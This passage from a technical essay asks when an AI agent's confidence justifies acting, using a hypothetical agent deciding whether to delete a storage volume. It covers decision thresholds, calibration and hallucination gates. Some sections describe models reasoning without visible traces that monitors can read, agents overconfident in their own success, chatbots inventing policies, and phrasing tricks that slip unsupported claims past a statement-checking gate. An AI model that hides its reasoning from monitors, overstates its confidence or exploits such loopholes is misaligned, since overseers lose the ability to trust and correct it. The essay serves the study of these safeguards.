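The results seem to conflict partly because the experiments intervened at different points. A prompt gives the model an initial tendency, which influences the reasoning, which in turn influences the action. Esakkiraja and colleagues intervened on the tendency, while Mouseli and Moayedi replaced the reasoning. Either intervention can have a large effect. A rationalisation may also help cause the action, as it probably did when Qwen3-4B wrote arguments for setting the volume to 100 and then did so. This chain remains an inference, because no experiment has tested all of it in one model.

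The tasks differ too. A model can often tell directly from the prompt whether a tool fits a request, and it has probably seen many similar cases in training, so the choice may be close to a habit. The prompt doesn't give the current value of a lock that has changed several times, so the model has to compute it.

Mouseli and Moayedi provide some evidence for this distinction within a single model. They asked Qwen3-8B directly whether files were locked and scored its answers by AUROC. When the prompt stated the current value, the model scored 0.99 with or without reasoning. When an odd number of toggles had made the stated value outdated, it scored 0.28 without reasoning, worse than chance, because it tended to repeat that value. Reasoning raised the score to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 when the stated value was outdated, with or without reasoning, so the pattern may not be general.

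The storage agent probably looks up the owner of an idle volume out of habit, and the reasoning it writes beforehand may add little. Its written reasoning is more likely to matter when it has to work out who is responsible for a volume that has changed owners three times.

The need to compute can't be the whole explanation, because even a simple decision can depend on the reasoning. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, it committed 112 violations involving log files. In 106 of them, the file's last stated value was "locked", with no toggle since, so the model didn't have to compute anything to avoid the mistake. Reasoning nearly eliminated these mistakes as well, presumably by connecting a fact in the prompt to the rule against touching locked files.

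### Harder problems without visible reasoning

A gate can rely less on a model's written reasoning when the model can compute more without writing. A standard language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can take before producing the next one. Writing a token and reading it back allows another pass through the layers. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) see monitoring this text as an opportunity for safety, because long chains of computation have to go through it.

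That advantage is shrinking. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected. One such property is the need to write out hard reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, without writing out any steps GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was on problems that would take about six minutes.

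Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that a base model gets better at unwritten reasoning as its perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lowering it is a central aim of pretraining. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve unwritten reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and mentions looped models, which run text through the same layers repeatedly. Looping would let a model take more steps without writing anything down.

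The boundary between habitual and computed choices therefore moves as models improve. Models with 8 or 9 billion parameters benefited greatly from writing out the locks, but a frontier model might track them without writing anything. If it could, a gate could no longer rely on the trace to contain the reasons for a difficult decision, though the model might still use the reasoning it does write.

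### Rewards for outputs also affect the reasoning

Developers can leave the reasoning ungraded, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but rewards for the output still affect it because the same weights write both. Suppose a model with weights θ receives a prompt *x*, writes reasoning *z* and then produces an output *y*. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a reward *r*(*y*) for the output alone changes the weights in the direction

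*r*(*y*) ∇θ [log π(*z* | *x*) + log π(*y* | *x*, *z*)],

where π is the model's probability of writing the text and ∇θ is the direction in which a change to the weights increases the bracketed expression fastest. The first term makes whatever reasoning preceded a rewarded output more likely, even though nobody graded it. A developer could remove that term, but the second would still change θ, and θ also writes the next trace.

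If people gave the storage agent higher ratings for confident replies, training would make "this volume may be unused" rarer in its replies. It could also make "probably" rarer in its reasoning, and the gate would lose one of its clearest warnings. The formula shows how this could happen but not how large the effect would be. Similarly, Korbak and colleagues say that in older models, which reason only when prompted to, the reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output. Wang, Low and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also make a model better at controlling what its reasoning contains.

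*Before Retrieval Begins* reports a small experiment in which training models on plain-text refusals also changed how often they called a tool for harmful requests. The rate fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. The training damaged other models. Qwen2.5-7B began repeating tool-call tokens, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling tools for harmless requests. Each result comes from a single training run. The experiment tested replies and tool calls, so it only indirectly supports the same worry about reasoning.

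Training can also make traces more useful. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method for training models to keep as much information as possible about their output in their reasoning. On three benchmarks, it helped monitors predict safety-related behaviour from the reasoning. It also restored much of this ability for models deliberately made harder to monitor. If the storage agent were trained this way, a gate would have a better chance of predicting the deletion, but it would still have to judge whether the agent's grounds were good enough.

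## When a hypothesis is good enough to state or act on

How confident an agent needs to be in a hypothesis depends on what it plans to do with it. A 90% chance that vol-7 is unused is enough to note in its reasoning trace, but the agent may need to be much more confident before deleting the volume. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, gives a simple rule for how confident it needs to be.

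### The threshold

Suppose that acting on a hypothesis gains B if the hypothesis is right and loses L if it is wrong, while doing nothing gains and loses nothing. If the hypothesis has probability *p* of being right, acting is worth

*p*B − (1 − *p*)L

on average. This is above zero only when

*p* > L/(B + L).

Only the ratio of L to B matters. The scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues is the special case in which B is one point.

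Several fields have their own version of this threshold. In medicine, Pauker and Kassirer proposed one in the 1970s. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) restates it as 1/(1 + *r*), where *r* is how much worse it is to leave a sick patient untreated than to treat them, divided by how much worse it is to treat a healthy patient than not to. This ratio corresponds to B/L.

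In machine learning, the rule belongs to classification with a reject option, in which a program that sorts inputs into categories may decline to choose. The classic source is Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and *c* for declining, the program should answer only when its most likely category has a probability above 1 − *c*. Compared with declining, a right answer gains *c* and a wrong one loses 1 − *c*, so the rule gives the same threshold.

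### Deleting vol-7

Suppose that deleting vol-7 saves $200 if nobody needs it and costs the company $50,000 if it holds the audit files. The confidence threshold for deleting it is then 50,000/50,200, or about 99.6%. At 90% confidence that nobody needs it, deletion loses $4,820 on average (0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 50,000 = −4,820).

Suppose the agent first takes a snapshot, a copy from which the company can restore the volume, and this cuts the loss from a wrong deletion to $100. The threshold falls to 33%, and deletion is worth $170. The agent could instead ask the owner, which costs $5 in somebody's time. If the answer is reliable, the agent deletes the volume only when nobody needs it, so asking is worth 0.9 × 200 − 5, or $175.

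| Step | Worth taking if the chance that vol-7 is unused exceeds | Average value at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Delete outright | 99.6% | −$4,820 |
| Take a snapshot, then delete | 33% | $170 |
| Ask the owner, then delete if unused | 2.5% | $175 |

The same evidence for a hypothesis can justify a note, a question or a reversible step without justifying a deletion. A gate therefore needs to check both the agent's confidence and how much harm the action would do if the agent were wrong.

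The figures for the safer steps depend on how reliable the snapshots and the owner's answers are. If a snapshot can't be restored, a wrong deletion costs the full $50,000. Each percentage point of failed snapshots takes about $50 off the average value, and above 3.4% the step loses money. Asking loses money if the owner mistakenly releases more than 3.5% of the volumes that somebody needs. An agent that asks and takes a snapshot is much less exposed to either failure.

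### What a question is worth

Decision theorists define an answer's value of information as the average value of the best choice after hearing it, minus the value of the best choice now. If snapshots are impossible, the agent's best choice now is to leave vol-7 alone, which is worth $0, so a reliable answer is worth $180. If snapshots are available, the best choice now is already worth $170, so the same answer adds only $10. In that case, if asking would take $15 of the owner's time, the agent should take the snapshot instead of asking.

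In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents that make this calculation before asking a user each question. The model lists possible answers, estimates how likely each is and how it would change the decision, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. They compared this method with several others, including asking until the model's confidence passes a fixed threshold. Their tasks included guessing an animal, where a correct answer earned 1 point, and diagnosing a disease, where it earned 10.

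The calculation matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its main advantage is that nobody has to find a new threshold for each task. But its probabilities come from the model, so it works only as well as those estimates do.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, nine in ten of the claims it gives a 90% probability should be true.

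The threshold rule can fail badly when the agent's stated probabilities are inaccurate, especially if the threshold is strict. Suppose the agent states a 99.8% chance that a volume is unused. If that figure is accurate, deleting the volume outright is worth about $100 on average. If such claims are right only 99% of the time, an error of less than one percentage point, deletion loses $302 on average.

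Such small errors are also hard to detect. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent is right more than 99.6% of the time would take about 750 independent cases without a mistake. For the 33% threshold, three would be enough. A snapshot therefore reduces the harm from a mistake and makes it far easier to show that the agent is good enough.

Calibration isn't sufficient either. If 60% of idle volumes are unused, an agent that states 60% for every one is perfectly calibrated and can't tell any of them apart. The Brier score captures both problems. For *n* claims with stated probabilities *cᵢ* and outcomes *Yᵢ* (1 if true, 0 if false), it is

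BS = (1/*n*) Σ (*cᵢ* − *Yᵢ*)²,

and lower is better. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the score splits into a part for calibration, a part for separating easy cases from hard ones, and a part that depends only on the overall success rate. The agent that always states 60% scores 0.24. An agent that correctly gives two thirds of the volumes a 90% chance and the rest no chance is equally well calibrated, but scores 0.06.

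A model may also be calibrated on average but miscalibrated for particular groups. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021) points out that a single threshold assumes confidence is equally accurate everywhere. An agent's confidence could be accurate for test volumes but too high for archives, which people rarely read but may badly need. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and recommends separate thresholds for different categories.

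### How accurate is stated confidence?

Agents tend to be overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. If the storage agent were that far off, even the snapshot plan would lose money on average, because its expected value is $131 at a 77% chance of success but -$34 at 22%.

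Estimates made before the task tended to distinguish successes from failures better than reviews afterwards, even though they were based on less information. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that confidence consistently exceeded the success rate, and suggests this is because an agent that has already chosen an action tends to justify it. This fits another result from Kaddour and colleagues, who got the best calibration by telling the model to look for bugs.

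A model may fail to act on its confidence even when that confidence is informative. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned one point, abstaining scored zero, and a wrong answer lost points, with the penalty varying from 0.1 to 100. The models answered almost everything whatever the penalty, and an explicit instruction to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

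Software then applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.537 to −0.087. This is good evidence for applying the rule outside the model. But the models' stated confidence was too high, so even with the right rule all ten scores stayed below zero, and every model would have done better by never answering.

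*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Without being given a threshold, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 67.5%, and abstained more below that. This confidence came from the researchers' calibrated measure, not from a number the model wrote, which may partly explain the difference. By the threshold formula, 67.5% is appropriate if a mistake does about twice as much harm as a right answer does good. That could be reasonable for trivia, but wrongly deleting vol-7 does 250 times as much harm as correctly deleting it does good.

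Training can improve confidence estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training an agent on whether its practice attempts succeeded, which made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal of the outcome. But the signal predicts whether the whole attempt will reach its goal, not whether the current step is right. An agent could be 95% sure of completing a storage clean-up and still have no good estimate of whether its step on vol-7 is right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cautions that a scoring rule can give a model a reason to abstain but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

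### Reasoning and rare false alarms

Reasoning before a decision usually makes the decision more accurate, as it did for Han and colleagues' business assistant. But *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple, 2025) found that reasoning can make a model worse when false alarms must be very rare.

Models classified text as safe or unsafe, and judged whether answers were faithful to the supplied documents. Each model did both tasks with and without reasoning first. The researchers used the probability of the verdict token, such as "Unsafe", as the model's confidence. They raised the confidence needed to flag a text until the model flagged at most 1% of harmless texts, then measured recall, the share of unsafe texts it still caught.

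Reasoning generally raised accuracy. But at the strict cut-off, a version of Llama-3-8B trained for the safety task detected 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it.

The cause was overconfidence in wrong verdicts. In one example, a model gave a harmless text a 9% chance of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% by the end. After reasoning, most probabilities were close to 0 or 1 whether the verdict was right or wrong, so a stricter cut-off couldn't separate wrong verdicts from correct ones. Presumably the model had already stated a conclusion in its reasoning, and the verdict token mostly repeated it.

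For the storage agent, a false alarm would be marking a needed volume as unused. Suppose that 90% of idle volumes are unused and that a classifier had the same error rates as the Llama model. Without reasoning, 99.7% of the volumes it marked as unused would really be unused, just above the threshold for outright deletion. With reasoning, only 99.2% would be, and deleting the marked volumes would lose money. The classifier would wrongly mark 1% of the needed volumes either way, but with reasoning it would find too few unused volumes for the savings to cover the losses from deleting needed ones.

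Asking a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked worse still. These are the average recalls for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on the safety tests, again with at most 1% false alarms:

| Source of the confidence score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict token | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Number the model states | 10.0% | 15.5% |

On several tests, stated confidence caught nothing at this cut-off. The two kinds of score ranked texts similarly, but models state only a few different numbers, so the cut-off can't be set finely.

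Averaging the token scores from both modes mostly recovered the advantages of each. On one set of questions about COVID-19, reasoning raised the share of unfaithful answers that QwQ-32B caught from 26.6% to 70.6%, and averaging the two scores raised it to 79.2%. All these models are now old, so the size of the effect may differ for current ones. It still seems sound to test a gate at the false-alarm rate it will have to meet rather than by its average accuracy.

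A model's uncertainty during its reasoning may be a better guide to whether its answer is right than its confidence at the end. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty at every token in five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. One measure, entropy, is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. They summarised how each measure changed over the reasoning and trained a classifier on these summaries to predict whether the final answer would be right.

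On school mathematics problems, the best AUROC was 0.807, or 0.801 using only the first 300 tokens. A harness could therefore stop some bad attempts early. On a logic test, AUROC ranged from 0.799 for one model to little better than chance for others.

In wrong traces, uncertainty was generally higher and fell less as the reasoning went on. But one estimate of how well the training data supports the final answer was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, so a model's apparent familiarity with its conclusion is not reassuring. A signal with an AUROC of 0.8 is far from enough to establish a probability of 99.6%, but it could help an agent decide which volumes to ask about first.

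### The reliance certificate

Calibrating confidence scores requires a record of right and wrong answers, but many recommendations have no clear right answer. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, September 2026) proposes a "reliance certificate", which tests whether a model's recommendation still holds when the question is changed. The paper uses "warrant" to mean the range of circumstances in which a recommendation holds, rather than its support from observations.

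The certificate has four tiers. The examples here apply them to the choice between deleting and keeping an idle volume:

| Tier | Change to the question | Example | Category if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | None | Ask again ten times | No Warrant |
| T1 | New wording, same decision | Swap the two options, or ask which is worse | No Warrant |
| T2 | Narrower circumstances | The volume belongs to the audit team | Conditional Warrant |
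| T3 | Broader or related circumstances | Any idle storage, including databases | Basic Warrant |

The first tier that fails determines the category. A recommendation that passes all four has Strong Warrant.

Vardi and Sedoc tested seven models on 100 everyday choices, such as whether hotels are usually nicer near an airport or in a resort area. GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations had No Warrant in 25 cases, Conditional in 26, Basic in 13 and Strong in 36. Llama-3.1-8B's recommendations had No Warrant in 81 cases.

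With no right answers to compare against, the researchers checked in two other ways whether the categories were meaningful. Experts wrote or reviewed 40 further questions and assigned each a category in advance. Six models' certificates matched the experts' category in 30% to 60% of cases, compared with about 25% expected from random assignment. On the original 100 questions, people also agreed with one another more when a model's certificate was stronger. The correlation ranged from 0.145 to 0.585 and was statistically significant for six of the seven models.

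The certificate measures something different from stated confidence. GPT-5.4-mini stated 100% confidence about whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue, but its recommendation changed when the researchers repeated or reworded the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 stated only 45% confidence about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, yet its recommendation passed every test.

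The main weakness is that a recommendation can be stable and wrong. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a model that resists changing its answers could earn Strong Warrant for everything. This worry is realistic, because Ding found that nearly half of GPT-4.1's consistent answers to science questions were wrong. Agreement among people doesn't prove a recommendation right either, since they can share a mistake. None of the tests adds an observation about the volume.

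A certificate is probably most useful for finding out which facts to check. If the agent recommends deleting an idle volume but changes its recommendation when the volume belongs to the audit team, it should look up the owner before acting. The lookup takes one database query and the certificate takes about 30 model queries, so computing a certificate makes sense only when nobody knows which facts matter. Vardi and Sedoc don't offer the certificate as a rule for action. They point out that the same certificate may be enough for a reversible, low-stakes decision but not for one that is hard to undo.

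### Without a trustworthy probability

The agent often has no record to calibrate its probabilities against, as with the storage agent's guesses about one company's volumes. The threshold can still help, because the agent only needs to know whether the probability is above or below it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point about Chow's rule. If the threshold is 80%, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

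It can also help to start from a rough probability, *p*, as Nixon and colleagues do, and work out how large the benefit of acting would have to be relative to the harm. That ratio is (1 − *p*)/*p*. In their example, a woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms has about a 6% chance of developing an infection. Antibiotics are justified only if failing to treat her would be at least 16 times as bad as treating her unnecessarily. A doctor can judge that this is implausible without putting a number on either harm.

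Suppose the company's engineers can agree only that the chance of vol-7 being unused is between 70% and 95%. To justify deleting it, the gain must be at least 0.43 times the loss if the chance is 70%, or 0.05 times the loss if it is 95%. The gain from outright deletion is only 0.004 times the loss, so it isn't justified anywhere in that range. With a snapshot, the gain is twice the loss, so deletion is justified without a more precise estimate.

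A confidence threshold can miss a case unlike anything the agent or the engineers have seen, because the model may still be very confident about it. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish these novel cases, where the model has no relevant experience, from ambiguous ones, where the available information doesn't settle the answer. If the storage agent finds a type of volume that appears nowhere in its test records, the company should have it ask a person, whatever confidence it states.

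Other remedies don't use the probability. A gate can score how unsupported a statement is, or a harness can execute an action tentatively and keep a way to undo it.

A storage agent that never deletes anything makes no wrong deletions, but it also saves no money, so abstaining every time is not a solution. *Coherence Under Commitment* (Mohammad and Hasan, 2026) tested four small models on logic problems and checked whether each model endorsed both a conclusion and its opposite. Qwen2.5-3B almost never did, but it committed to an answer on only 7.4% of the problems. Reports of an agent's error rate should therefore include how often it acts.

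The formula assumes that doing nothing costs nothing. If inaction costs D, and acting avoids that cost whether or not the hypothesis is right, the threshold falls to (L − D)/(B + L). Suppose the company's storage is full, a $10,000 outage is minutes away, and the agent can neither take a snapshot nor reach the owner. Deleting vol-7 would free enough space in time. The threshold is now about 80%, so a well-calibrated agent that is 90% sure the volume is unused should delete it. The agent needs evidence that the outage is coming as much as evidence that the volume is unused, because an agent that only guessed at the outage would reach the same conclusion.

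## Checking statements before they are released

In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page on the same website, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid $1,630.36 for two flights and then couldn't get a refund.

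In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024), a member of a tribunal in British Columbia, ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. Rivers found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers shouldn't have to check one page against another.

The airline never explained how the chatbot worked, and the conversation predated ChatGPT's release, so the reply may have come from an outdated script rather than a language model. The source of the error is clearer in a later case involving Cursor, an AI programming tool. freeCodeCamp (2026) describes how a customer might ask why switching laptops ended their session. In April 2025, Cursor's AI support bot told several customers who asked this that, for security, a subscription covered only one device. Cursor had no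 such policy, and a co-founder had to correct the claim in public.

Courts keep an unusually good record of invented statements because judges write about them. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a database of legal decisions in cases where AI produced false content, typically citations of cases that don't exist. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly count fell from 462 at the start of the year to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and doesn't consider the problem major.

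The decline may be smaller than it looks, because some cases from recent months may not have been found yet. According to freeCodeCamp, the database held 1,633 cases in late June, so it had grown by 701 by 23 November. The counts for the third and fourth quarters add up to only 493, and most of the other 208 are probably older cases that were found late.

The database also covers only what courts noticed. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million research papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were invented. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of the false references.

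Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the court cases involve people without a lawyer. But professionals make the same mistake, so assigning a person to check a model's output does not guarantee that errors are caught before release. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which advises OpenAI, filed a brief with more than 40 false citations, and the opposing lawyers found them.

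A made-up case is about the easiest false statement to catch, since anyone can look it up in court records. Checking whether a real case supports the argument is harder. Giving the model real sources doesn't eliminate false statements. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools that retrieved documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, though those tools are now old. A general gate therefore has to estimate how well the evidence supports a statement.

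### Scoring the lack of support

Hintsanen built a gate that checks a model's statements before they are released, without access to the model's internals or the right answer. It uses three measurements, each between 0 and 1.

To measure agreement, A, the software asks the model the same question three times and calculates the share of answers that match the most common one. For paraphrase stability, P, it rewords the question, asks again and measures how many words the new answer shares with the original answer. Citation coverage, C, is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the documents supplied with the question. Without documents, C is zero.

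The gate combines them into a score for the lack of support,

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3,

and abstains if S is above 0.55. In other words, it releases an answer if A, P and C add up to at least 1.35.

Suppose the storage agent has only vol-7's access records, which show no reads since April, and answers "vol-7 is unused" all three times. Only one of the two content words, "vol-7", appears in the records, so C is 0.5. If the answer to the reworded question shares 60% of its words with the original, S is 0.3 and the gate releases the statement. The check gives "unused" no more weight than the volume's name, even though "unused" was the word that needed evidence.

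Only C depends on evidence. A and P measure how consistent the model's answers are, which is at best a weak sign that they are correct. A model that gives the same answer every time scores 0.33 and passes even with no documents.

### Fifty questions, then a hundred

Hintsanen's main test had 50 questions in five groups of ten. The documents answered the questions in one group. In the other four groups, the answer was missing, two documents contradicted each other, the documents covered the right topic but left out the answer, or the prompt demanded a confident answer to an unanswerable question. The right response in those four was to abstain.

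Three OpenAI models answered under four conditions: with no safeguard, with an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, with the gate, and with both. The combination blocked an answer if either the model or the gate abstained. The table shows the share of right responses, and its last row is a calculation for comparison:

| Condition | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
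| No safeguard | 50% | 62% | 70% |
| Instruction | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| Gate | 76% | 80% | 82% |
| Both | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Abstaining on everything | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Because 40 of the 50 questions called for abstention, a program that never answered would have done about as well as the gate alone, although the gate answered all ten answerable questions correctly. A one-line instruction did far better overall, and adding the gate to it did not improve results for the two stronger models.

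The gate looks better in the second test, which had 100 questions and no documents. These are the shares of questions on which each model abstained:

| Condition | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Instruction | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| Gate | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Both | 100% | 98% | 100% |

GPT-3.5-turbo often did not follow the instruction, but the gate compensated. Hintsanen concludes that a gate guarantees a minimum level of abstention however capable the model is.

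But this test can't show that the gate distinguishes good answers from bad ones, because it counts even true answers as failures. A gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%. With C fixed at zero, an answer passes only if A and P add up to 1.35, and P depends on shared words. A model seldom phrases a full sentence the same way twice, which is probably why almost nothing got through.

GPT-4o-mini let through 2% with both safeguards but nothing with the instruction alone. Adding a second safeguard should never increase what is released, so the difference is presumably noise from the model's replies varying between runs.

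Hintsanen writes that the gate adds no value if combining it with the instruction doesn't reduce hallucination below the level of the instruction alone. Both tests found no such reduction for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All three models tested are old, and current models may follow such an instruction even more reliably. In that case the gate, which needs about 22 model calls per question, would mostly add cost.

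### When the sources disagree

The gate's worst results came from the ten questions with contradictory documents. For GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, it released seven answers out of ten. The models had picked one document's answer and stuck to it. In these cases A was at least 0.67, P at least 0.46 and C at least 0.26. Even if one answer had the lowest value of all three, its score would be

S = 1 − (0.67 + 0.46 + 0.26)/3 ≈ 0.54,

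just under the limit of 0.55. Higher values only make it easier to pass.

Lowering the limit slightly would stop that borderline answer, but it wouldn't stop a model from repeating one side of a dispute word for word. Suppose the storage agent finds a note that retires vol-7 and a newer one in which the audit team asks to keep it. If the agent always reports the first note, A and P are high, and C is also high because the words appear in a document.

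Word overlap would probably have missed Air Canada's mistake too, because "you can claim after travel" and "you cannot claim after travel" share nearly all their words. Hintsanen recommends a separate check for contradictions between the sources, and suggests that testing whether one text implies another would work better than counting words. The instruction was a fairly good substitute here, since with it GPT-4o-mini went from answering all ten of these questions to answering none.

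freeCodeCamp recommends a better measure of agreement for support bots, which is to ask a question five times and group the answers by meaning instead of wording. If the meanings differ, the bot is probably making the answer up. That would fix the problem of P penalising harmless rewording. It might not have caught Cursor's bot, though, because the bot reportedly gave several customers the same false rule.

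### Matching the wording to the evidence

A gate that can only release or block a statement treats "vol-7 is unused" and "vol-7 may be unused" alike, unless their scores differ. *Normative Admissibility Framework for Agent Speech Acts* (Romanchuk, 2026) proposes rules that allow stronger wording when the evidence is stronger. It is an Internet-Draft, a type of working document for the organisation that develops internet standards. It was an individual's proposal and expired in July 2026.

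The rules extend the idea behind semantic laundering, that passing through a tool doesn't make a claim better supported. Each piece of evidence has a label. It is factual if it concerns the state of the world and contextual if it concerns the user's goals or circumstances. It is strong if someone or something has observed or confirmed it, and weak if a model inferred it. The labels determine what the agent may state:

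| Evidence | Permitted statements |
|---|---|
| Strong factual, with no contextual evidence or strong contextual evidence | Assertion, conditional, refusal |
| Strong factual with weak contextual | Conditional, refusal |
| Weak factual | Conditional, refusal |
| Contextual only, or none | Refusal |

Software then classifies the statement by looking for particular words, mostly in its first sentence. "Should" and "recommend" indicate an assertion, "if" and "unless" a conditional, "cannot determine" a refusal, and phrases such as "has status" a plain description. Anything else counts as an assertion, so that an agent can't escape the rules by being vague.

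Suppose the storage agent's only evidence is the verdict of `usage_expert`, the tool that is itself a language model. Under the draft, the harness must label this verdict as inferred, so it is weak factual evidence. Here is what would happen to five possible statements:

| Statement | Classification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "vol-7 is unused." | Assertion | Blocked |
| "If the audit team has no files on it, delete vol-7." | Conditional | Released |
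| "I cannot determine whether anyone needs vol-7." | Refusal | Released |
| "vol-7 has status unused." | Description | Released |
| "I cannot determine who created vol-7, but nobody uses it." | Refusal | Released |

The first three results are sensible. The rules stop the agent from presenting another model's opinion as fact, but still let it report something useful. They need no third model as a judge, and the same input always gives the same result, so an engineer can trace why the gate blocked a statement.

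The last two statements make the same claim that the gate blocked in the first row. The gate requires only some factual evidence, however weak, for a description and none for a refusal. The software checks for refusals first, so an unsupported claim can pass if the sentence opens with two words that make it look like a refusal.

Romanchuk acknowledges that misclassified statements may escape the rules, but even the draft's examples are hard to classify. The software must check for "should" before it checks for "if", so "If revenue impact is critical, Task X should be prioritized" seems to count as an assertion, yet the draft lists it as a conditional.

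Another loophole lets an agent use a conditional to make a claim without evidence. The permission table allows only a refusal when there is no evidence, but the procedure accepts any conditional with a stated condition without first checking whether evidence exists. An agent with no evidence about vol-7 could therefore state "vol-7 is unused, assuming the records are complete."

The rules also don't check whether evidence is relevant to the claim, and use only the strongest factual item available. If the agent has the access records, they count as strong factual evidence, so it may assert "vol-7 is unused" even though the records show only a lack of reads. A confirmed record of the volume's size would also permit the assertion. Strangely, adding a guess about the user's priorities would block it again, because the rules treat any contextual evidence the agent has as evidence it used.

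Refusing is always acceptable under the draft, which is defensible in a rule about whether statements are supported, since a refusal claims little. Romanchuk distinguishes acceptable responses from desirable ones and leaves each application to limit excessive refusals. But an agent that refused every request would comply perfectly with the draft, just as a program that never answered would score 100% on Hintsanen's second test.

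### A certificate for each verdict

A stricter proposal centres on the test of relevance that the draft lacks. Jülich (2026) argues in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* that when an AI system's claims may affect public debate, health, liberty or legal status, it should assert or deny something only if it can show a certificate. This is a structured record of the grounds for the claim, which an auditor can check and the public can challenge. Without one, the system would have to answer "Undetermined".

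The idea comes from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that nobody may assert that something exists without a way to construct it. Jülich applies this only to what a machine may declare, not to truth in general. On this view, a good track record isn't enough because a citizen who doubts one verdict from a usually reliable chatbot has nothing specific to dispute. A reporter can answer for a mistake afterwards, but there may be nobody to answer for a chatbot's verdict, so the verdict has to come with its grounds.

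The paper's fictional example is a chatbot that citizens ask whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption over oil leases. An institution, not the model, has defined what counts. The chatbot may assert corruption only when every condition has support:

| Condition | At first | After a congressional committee reports |
|---|---|---|
| The secretary held office and awarded the leases | Official records | Official records |
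| The secretary received payments | Incomplete records | Subpoenaed records |
| The lease terms were below market value | No adequate valuation | Valuation evidence |
| The payments were worth at least $500,000 | Between $300,000 and $800,000 | Between $760,000 and $840,000 |
| The payments were in exchange for the terms | No official finding | The committee's finding |

At first the chatbot answers "Undetermined" and lists what is established and what is missing. After the report, it may assert corruption and attach the certificate. A citizen who accepts every fact can still ask who set the $500,000 limit and why.

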